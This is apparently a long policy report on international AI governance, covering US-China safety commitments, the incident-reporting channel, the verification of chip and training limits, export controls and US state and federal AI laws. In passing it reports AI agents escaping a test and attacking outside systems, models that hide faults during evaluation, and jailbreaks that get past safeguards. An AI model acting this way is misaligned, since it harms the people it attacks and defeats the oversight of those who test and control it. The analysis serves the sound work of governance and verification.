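If the competing powers are companies, frontier AI already has many of them. Ten leading developers would have 45 pairwise relationships to monitor. If five were American and five Chinese, and each government supervised its own, there would be only 11 relationships, ten between a government and a company and one between the two governments. Government supervision therefore makes a race among many companies easier to manage, but it also makes the companies' rules depend on fewer decisions. If one government abandons the agreement, all five of its companies are freed from the rules at once.

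Companies can do part of this simplification themselves. The six signatories of the White House Accord have 15 relationships with one another, but they would need only six if they shared one inspector, like the nuclear industry's INPO. If they use separate auditors, as the accord allows, a company that wants to know whether its rivals are complying has to judge the work of up to five other auditors. Even a shared inspector would cover only companies that joined, and a Chinese developer would be unlikely to admit one based in the United States.

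In a bipolar order, companies' own rules depend heavily on relations between Washington and Beijing. Each government can watch the other closely and has the power to restrain its own companies, as Waltz thought superpowers could restrain their allies. But if the two governments treat AI as a contest that only one can win, a company that slows down will seem to be helping the enemy, and its government may press it to drop its safeguards rather than enforce them.

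A more multipolar order would put less of this pressure on companies but give them more competitors. The safeguards most likely to last would be those that remain useful even when a competitor abandons them. A company that protects its model weights from theft benefits even if its rivals are careless. Delaying a release for safety testing is harder to sustain, because with more developers, it is more likely that one of them will release a similar model untested.

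## Can safeguards bind AI companies in both the United States and China?

Chinese AI companies have made safety promises of their own, and China has more binding rules on AI than the US federal government does. A safeguard could cover developers in both countries if the companies made the same promises to one another or each government imposed matching rules at home, but neither approach has made much progress.

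### What Chinese companies have promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Two smaller Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later, but Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek had not signed by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with safety frameworks that year, and none was Chinese, so the Chinese signatories seem to have missed the deadline for publishing one.

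The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, which works under government ministries, issued a set of safety promises in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and computer systems, publish what their models can and cannot do, and support research on the safety of advanced AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found the promises strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments.

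The Chinese text, though, does not commit companies to setting a limit on intolerable risk or holding back a model that exceeds it, which is the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, tried to fill this gap by publishing a framework with "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but commercial developers do not have to follow it.

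American and Chinese developers also have no private body where they could check one another. When Wang and colleagues scored the companies' 2023 promises, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum were American, and no Chinese company is known to have joined since.

Even if a Chinese company joined, it would struggle to keep promises that its government opposed. Many Chinese technology companies have Communist Party committees, and state investors hold "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If a Chinese developer promised its American rivals never to help the military, it would have great difficulty refusing a government order to help. But dependence on the state can also make a promise more reliable, because a company has good reason to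 keep a pledge that its regulator helped to write.

### The Chinese rules that already apply

China's main rules on chatbots and similar services took effect in August 2023. Before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the service's safety and register it with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, companies had registered 346 services.

The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, ranging from content that threatens the state's power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-made text, images, audio and video. In January 2026, an amendment added AI safety to the Cybersecurity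 Law, a national statute, though only in general terms.

Companies must follow these rules even if they never agreed to them and even if a rival stops following them. But the rules mostly concern the content that services provide to the Chinese public. The 2023 rules don't cover a company that trains a model and uses it only internally, or a foreign user who downloads a Chinese open-weight model. The 95% refusal rate would not help if a Chinese developer's agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did.

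Chinese officials do worry about such dangers. The country's internet regulator has updated its AI safety framework to warn that AI could make large-scale cyberattacks easier, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The framework also stresses the need to watch for AI escaping human control. Earlier versions were guidance without penalties.

Competition has weakened Chinese rules as well as American ones. The first draft of the 2023 rules would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After companies and legal scholars objected, the final version required only effective steps to improve the data, and it added the exemption for models that a company doesn't offer to the public. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, Beijing treats security at home and competition abroad as separate matters, regulating the first strictly but remaining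 largely unwilling to accept foreign limits on the second.

### The incident line and the AI dialogue

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported that Bessent wanted both sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no government. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the trade talks and gave AI a single sentence.

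*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The two governments had already held formal AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, so in practice the new dialogue restarted earlier talks.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet lists the same two items but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,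 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The channel could still be useful. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered an attack, and a quick call could prevent them from retaliating. But the US government can only report what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The channel would work much better if companies had to watch their agents closely and report such incidents to their governments at once.

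Dialogue also depends on both governments being willing to talk, and China has sometimes refused during disputes. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended arms-control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. Holding the AI dialogue alongside trade talks puts it on a regular schedule, but also means a trade dispute could interrupt it.

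On 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda, saying he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported that the next round was due on 27 November. Shared tests could eventually lead to shared standards, but nothing the two governments published in September requires any company to run a test or delay a model.

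### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

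VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included either version. Xinhua's official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Both governments therefore support human control in general, but the public evidence for a military agreement comes from one American official.

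The word "involved" is also weak. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision, though he may have no time to question the list. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He added that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

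Xi had made a narrower agreement with Biden in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. That agreement had no means of verification either, but each government could at least cite the other's published words. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

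### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented his remarks as a response to the American executives. A blunter editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and exclude the country from global decisions about AI, according to Mint.

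Chinese experts had not changed their minds by December. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He thought regulation should make AI systems trustworthy rather than hold the technology back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, drawing on a report in the *South China Morning Post*).

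It is easy to see why China might suspect Amodei's motives. He wants American companies to slow down, but he also wants tighter limits on chip exports so that China cannot use the time to catch up. China is a few months behind, so a joint slowdown on those terms would preserve the American lead, much as the Washington Naval Treaty kept Japan's fleet smaller than America's. Xi told Trump in Washington that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*.

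The US government is also an obstacle. In the same week, Trump called fears of AI taking over "a hoax", and he wrote during Xi's visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding that this was China's position too. Bessent said in September that AI companies "can slow down anytime they want to", but in November he argued that they needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. A company that paused because of his September remark could find that official policy matched his November one.

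Gao's distinction suggests that the two countries might still agree on rules for testing, incident reporting and human control, because these do not require the country that is behind to accept its position permanently. A limit on the pace of progress would require this unless it let that country catch up first, and the United States would be very unlikely to agree to let that happen.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

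The United States and China have agreed before to limit how they use a secretive technology. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" computer theft of trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for military or political purposes. China had good reason to make a deal, because the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies the year before and was preparing sanctions.

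Hacking from China fell, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by 72 groups it believed were working from China had dropped by roughly 90% in about three years. It pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure as other likely causes. Some of the hackers may also have become better at hiding. CrowdStrike, another security company, detected attempts to hack American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement.

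The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries, allegedly with the help of China's main civilian intelligence agency. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the United States had imposed tariffs partly because of Chinese hacking. The threat of penalties if China broke its promise was therefore a weaker deterrent.

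The 2015 agreement had advantages that the Shenzhen understanding lacks. The two governments published matching promises, and private security companies could see some of the break-ins on their customers' networks. Nobody outside a Chinese or American command centre can see whether a person really made a decision there. Even with its advantages, the 2015 agreement probably restrained China for no more than three years.

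### What could outsiders check?

The biggest data centres are visible from space and use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, but it is much harder to learn what the chips inside them are doing.

| What an agreement might limit | How outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records, factory visits, location checks | Smuggled chips and undeclared Chinese production |
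| Large data centres | Satellite images and power use | What the chips are computing |
| Large training runs | Records or monitors on the chips | Runs on hidden chips or spread across small sites |
| Released open-weight models | Download and test them | Faults that a model hides during tests |
| Models in internal use | Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the company | Almost everything, if the company or state refuses entry |

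*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how countries could oversee work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several of these methods at once. The paper concludes that the methods could eventually work, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

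Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare a sample with what the developer had declared. If a developer uses a share f of its chips for a forbidden project, and inspectors choose k chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of those chips is

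1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a developer uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the developer has fifty thousand chips or a million. If it uses 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000. A forbidden project large enough to matter would usually need many chips, which makes it easier to detect.

The calculation only works for chips that the inspectors know about. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 chips for the final training run of its V3 model, published in December 2024. That run took about eight weeks. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts,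 including its server and cooling, the system used about 3 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary data centres.

Today's leading models need far more computing power to train than V3 did, so a limit on the largest training runs could still cover them. But a limit on training alone would miss some progress, because developers also improve models after the main training run and by letting them compute for longer before they answer.

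Open-weight models are easier to test than closed ones because outsiders don't need permission. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, published tests of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Chinese officials might doubt these results because the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, but Chinese researchers can download the same model and repeat the tests.

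They can't do the same with the leading American models, because the weights are secret and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer the models in China. In this respect, China has more reason than the United States to complain about verification. Shared test methods, which Bessent put on the November agenda, would help only if each country let the other see the results for its closed models.

None of these checks would reveal much about a system that a military or company uses in secret. Inspectors also face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, because a monitor that reads everything on a chip would expose the owner's designs and plans. Baker and colleagues want devices that reveal only whether a developer followed a rule, but the devices would have to work in real data centres run by people trying to defeat them.

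### When Washington overrules American companies

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order suspending foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate its foreign users from the rest, so it turned the models off for everyone, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

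Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the problem was narrow and that the ability the jailbreak exposed was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic therefore judged that the models could stay in use, but the government overruled it.

The order shows that a state can quickly impose a safeguard that a company does not want, and that the safeguard may be a poor one. The order restricted access by nationality, although an American criminal can do as much harm with a jailbreak as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, everyone else could have kept using the models with the fault still in them.

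Yao Xu and Guo Borui, who wrote the Fudan analysis, emphasised the harm to Anthropic. The day before, Amodei had published an essay calling for tighter chip controls and for government power to block dangerous models. They concluded that a company which ties itself to national strategy may suffer for it. This point is fair, although it comes from a Chinese criticism of an American company that favours restrictions on China. Foreign customers now know that Washington can end their access to an American model at short notice, whatever its developer has promised them.

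American companies have more room to resist their government than Chinese companies do, because they can criticise it publicly, as Anthropic did, and challenge it in court. Still, a promise between companies can last only if neither government decides to override it.

### Chip export controls

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These limits bind Nvidia whether it agrees or not, but they have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It allowed H20 sales again that summer. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200.

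By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales to China of nearly 880,000 chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues described. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was building its own chips.

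Washington also tried to close a gap in the rules that let Chinese developers use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting such rentals, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The dispute did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting three days later.

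Enforcement has depended partly on what Nvidia knows about its customers. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. *The New York Times* reported that Commerce Department agents had investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its trade blacklist.

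Shortly before Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia then announced new checks, including a requirement that some foreign cloud companies verify where its chips are. Lawmakers from both parties were trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill at the time. This fits the theory that companies restrain themselves when they face the threat of regulation, and it suggests that Nvidia could have asked for such checks earlier.

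The White House also pressured Nvidia. After Huang resigned, Trump and Vance urged the board to take him back, and he was chief executive again by 23 November. Nvidia's presence at the December accord meeting is therefore almost no evidence of whether the company would keep its promises under a new leader.

Chip controls can slow Chinese developers but don't make them more careful. Washington could instead offer chips on condition that the buyers accept safety tests or inspections, as Belfield proposed. That offer is worth less each year if Chinese companies learn to manage without American chips. China would also have little reason to trust it if the chip controls kept changing.

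Location checks that enforce export controls on chips could also help verify an AI agreement, since inspectors need to know where the chips are. But Chinese officials have already objected to the idea. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking features or "backdoors" that would allow someone to control them remotely. Nvidia said they did not. Both countries would accept location checks only if engineers from each could examine the tracking device and confirm that the other side could not use it to spy or shut the chips down.

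## Do rules made by democratic institutions last longer?

US limits on chip exports bind Nvidia without its consent, but the government has changed them repeatedly since 2022. A government can drop its own rule as easily as a company can, unless the law makes that difficult. How long a public rule lasts therefore depends partly on how many people must agree to remove it.

### The case for public law

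A law applies even to companies that did not agree to it. The White House Accord, by contrast, does not cover Microsoft or Amazon, because they did not sign it. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but it still has to meet the duties the code explains, because the AI Act imposes them.

Laws also carry penalties. In the game between Company A and Company B, a large enough legal penalty made keeping the safeguard A's better choice whatever B did. Some penalties are too small to have this effect. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The fine alone would not deter an executive who stood to lose $500 million by waiting a month. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company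 with revenue of $20 billion.

A company can rewrite its policy in private and then announce the result, whereas a legislature has to publish a bill and vote on it. Opponents of the bill therefore have time to organise, and voters know whom to blame.

Finally, public law rests on consent. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects to Sam Altman's view that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, because nobody elected him to make that choice. She cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. People who lose a fair vote may accept the result more readily than a decision by executives they cannot remove.

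Voters can also consent to removing a safeguard. The Republican platform promised before the 2024 election to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so Trump had a democratic mandate to cancel it when he won.

### Could a citizens' assembly set the pace?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, wants ordinary people to decide more directly. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues for assemblies whose members are chosen by lot, like a jury. In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, applied the idea to the speed of AI development.

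Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, describes a race between companies inside a race between governments. The fear that China will win is the main argument American companies and officials use against binding rules, so ending the race between governments would remove the best excuse for the race between companies. She considers both races stag hunts, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. The two sides would need reliable inspections and a witness both believed. Evaluators whom the companies bring in, and whose work they limit, could not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

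A worldwide assembly would take years to organise. In an essay from August, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore suggests starting with something faster:

1. AI services such as ChatGPT ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People discuss and correct the draft with one another in online groups.
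3. Citizens' assemblies and referendums in many countries feed into a global assembly, which can approve, change or replace the earlier text.

Landemore admits that the users would not represent humanity and that a few companies would control the models summarising their views. She also cites an *Economist* investigation that found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in a survey of 88 countries.

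Smaller experiments have shown that ordinary people can do this work. Tech Policy Press' *Public participation is essential to decide the future of AI* describes forty randomly selected Americans from 21 states who discussed high-risk AI over eight days. Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. But neither group had to make a decision that would have required a major sacrifice from a company or government.

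No court could enforce the assembly's text. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades. That is slow for a rule about models that change every few months. She also assumes that the United States and China would both prefer a shared slowdown to winning alone, which is doubtful. Even if both governments agreed to take part, Americans might not trust how the Chinese members were chosen or believe that they could speak freely.

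A citizens' assembly has the most effect when a binding procedure follows it. In Ireland, an assembly recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and voters changed the constitution in a referendum the next year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to put forward an assembly's climate proposals "without filter", but his government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

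A citizens' assembly might suit AI better in a more limited role. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. This would not slow urgent decisions, and officials would know that citizens would review them.

### How long have AI rules lasted?

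Since 2023, governments and companies have ended or postponed several prominent AI safeguards.

| Safeguard | Start | End or change | Time | Who changed it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months | Trump cancelled it alone |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause even if rivals did not | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months | Anthropic published a new policy |
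| EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems | August 2024 | July 2026 | 24 months, but never applied | The European Parliament and member governments passed a law postponing them |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | May 2026 | 24 months, but never applied | The state legislature replaced it and the governor signed the new law |

The company's pledge lasted longest. The two statutes also look worse on closer inspection, because lawmakers changed the rules during the time they had given companies to prepare.

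The EU's rules for high-risk AI cover systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July and delayed them until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses, so competition was part of the reason.

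Colorado's law aimed to prevent AI from discriminating in similar decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued to stop it. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have influenced legislators, but Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

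Four cases are weak evidence about which kind of rule lasts longer. If each rule had been equally likely to last longest, the company's pledge would still have done so one time in four. The rules also covered different things. Anthropic's pledge dealt with catastrophic risks from its own models, while the Colorado and high-risk EU rules dealt mostly with unfair decisions by many kinds of business. All four faced the same race and much the same politics, so they are not independent tests.

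The table also leaves out rules that have survived. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's frontier AI law since January 2026. The companies' 2023 promises to the White House have remained formally in place for more than three years, perhaps because that requires so little of the companies. Older statutes are better evidence that public law can last. The Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners share the cost of a serious nuclear accident, dates from 1957.

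How each rule ended is more informative than how long it lasted. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The Commission proposed the EU postponement in November 2025, so companies and campaigners had eight months to argue about it. The high-risk duties remain law and will apply on their new dates unless Parliament and the member governments agree on another delay, whereas Anthropic has set no date for restoring its old pledge.

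### Executive orders and statutes

The next president could cancel Trump's executive orders on AI with a signature in January 2029, just as Trump cancelled Biden's. An executive order can suit an urgent problem, but companies have little reason to base long-term plans on one.

To repeal a statute, Congress usually needs a majority in the House and 60 of the 100 senators, because 41 senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate. The president must then sign the repeal, or two-thirds of each house must vote to override a veto. A safety law passed in 2027 could therefore survive an election its supporters lose, if 41 senators are still willing to defend it.

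Congress and the president can get around this protection. Congress can pass some budget measures with a simple majority in the Senate, and could use them to take away an agency's funding. A president can appoint officials who rarely enforce a law. Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador, complains in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) that the federal AI testing centre has been renamed twice but is still part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Courts can make officials carry out clear legal duties, but can do less about a slow investigation or a small budget.

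The obstacles that protect a statute also make it hard to pass. This may be why two US presidents have issued orders on frontier AI, but Congress still has not passed a comprehensive statute.

### The laws that already apply

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model before release. All covered developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

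California mostly lets each developer decide how safe its models must be. SB 53 makes a company's promises in its safety framework enforceable, but the company can rewrite them. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year before he signed SB 53. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Large AI companies argued that it would damage innovation in California. Fear of losing an industry can therefore weaken a law before it passes, and comparing how long laws last does not capture this effect.

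New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has also added a frontier AI law, SB 315.

The EU's duties on general-purpose models apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, wherever it is based. Providers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies. The July postponement did not delay these duties, although they are the part of the AI Act that most directly concerns frontier developers.

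These laws reach further than the White House Accord, but each sets a threshold that leaves some models out. The Act presumes that a model needs the strictest treatment if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but the number of dangerous models it misses grows as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

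### Washington's attempts to override state laws

State laws are also vulnerable to preemption. In May 2025 the House voted to ban most state AI laws for ten years, as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

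Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, points out that an executive order cannot cancel a state law. States have not waited for a court to confirm this. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the tech industry's objections. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a different theory, that existing federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to decide this.

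Political pressure can work where the law is doubtful. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Republican Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then won a state Senate seat by defeating a sitting member of his own party, and he plans to bring the bill back.

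The case for a single national law is stronger than these tactics suggest. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says companies face conflicting state rules. For example, some online safety laws make a company check users' ages while limiting the personal information it may use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that small businesses have the most trouble with such conflicts and could withdraw from some states. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

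CCIA also estimates that federal preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The figure has little to do with frontier safety laws, which affect only a few very large developers.

In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. Fiefia, one of the signatories, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

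The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would have stopped states from putting new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that sets a "floor", so that stricter state laws would survive and only weaker ones would be overridden. Someone would still have to decide which laws are stricter, since one state might require faster reports and another more thorough audits.

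A federal floor should make safeguards more durable because it leaves state laws in place. Suppose three states each have a 30% chance of repealing their law within five years. If they decide independently, the chance that all three repeal is 2.7%, and a national developer would probably follow any remaining law everywhere. If a federal law with the same 30% chance of repeal replaces all three, the risk of having no safeguard is about eleven times as high. In practice, the advantage of a floor is smaller because the states' decisions are linked and Congress could later turn the floor into a ceiling.

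### What could the new Congress pass?

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House.

Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described his approach to AI as "all gas, no brakes". Kornbluh reports that he said in China that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders is more hopeful, and told McQue that Trump "changes his mind every day" (2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

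Two detailed proposals would set rules for frontier developers: the FRONTIER Act and a draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress, based on the framework it published in June. In an essay that month, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that a transparency law was no longer enough. He wanted mandatory tests and a government power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, as happens with cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

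Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, take a third position. They wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that the government, rather than AI companies, should set the safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed and published the letter (ARI, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Civil-society letter |
|---|---|---|---|
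| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Developers of "advanced AI" |
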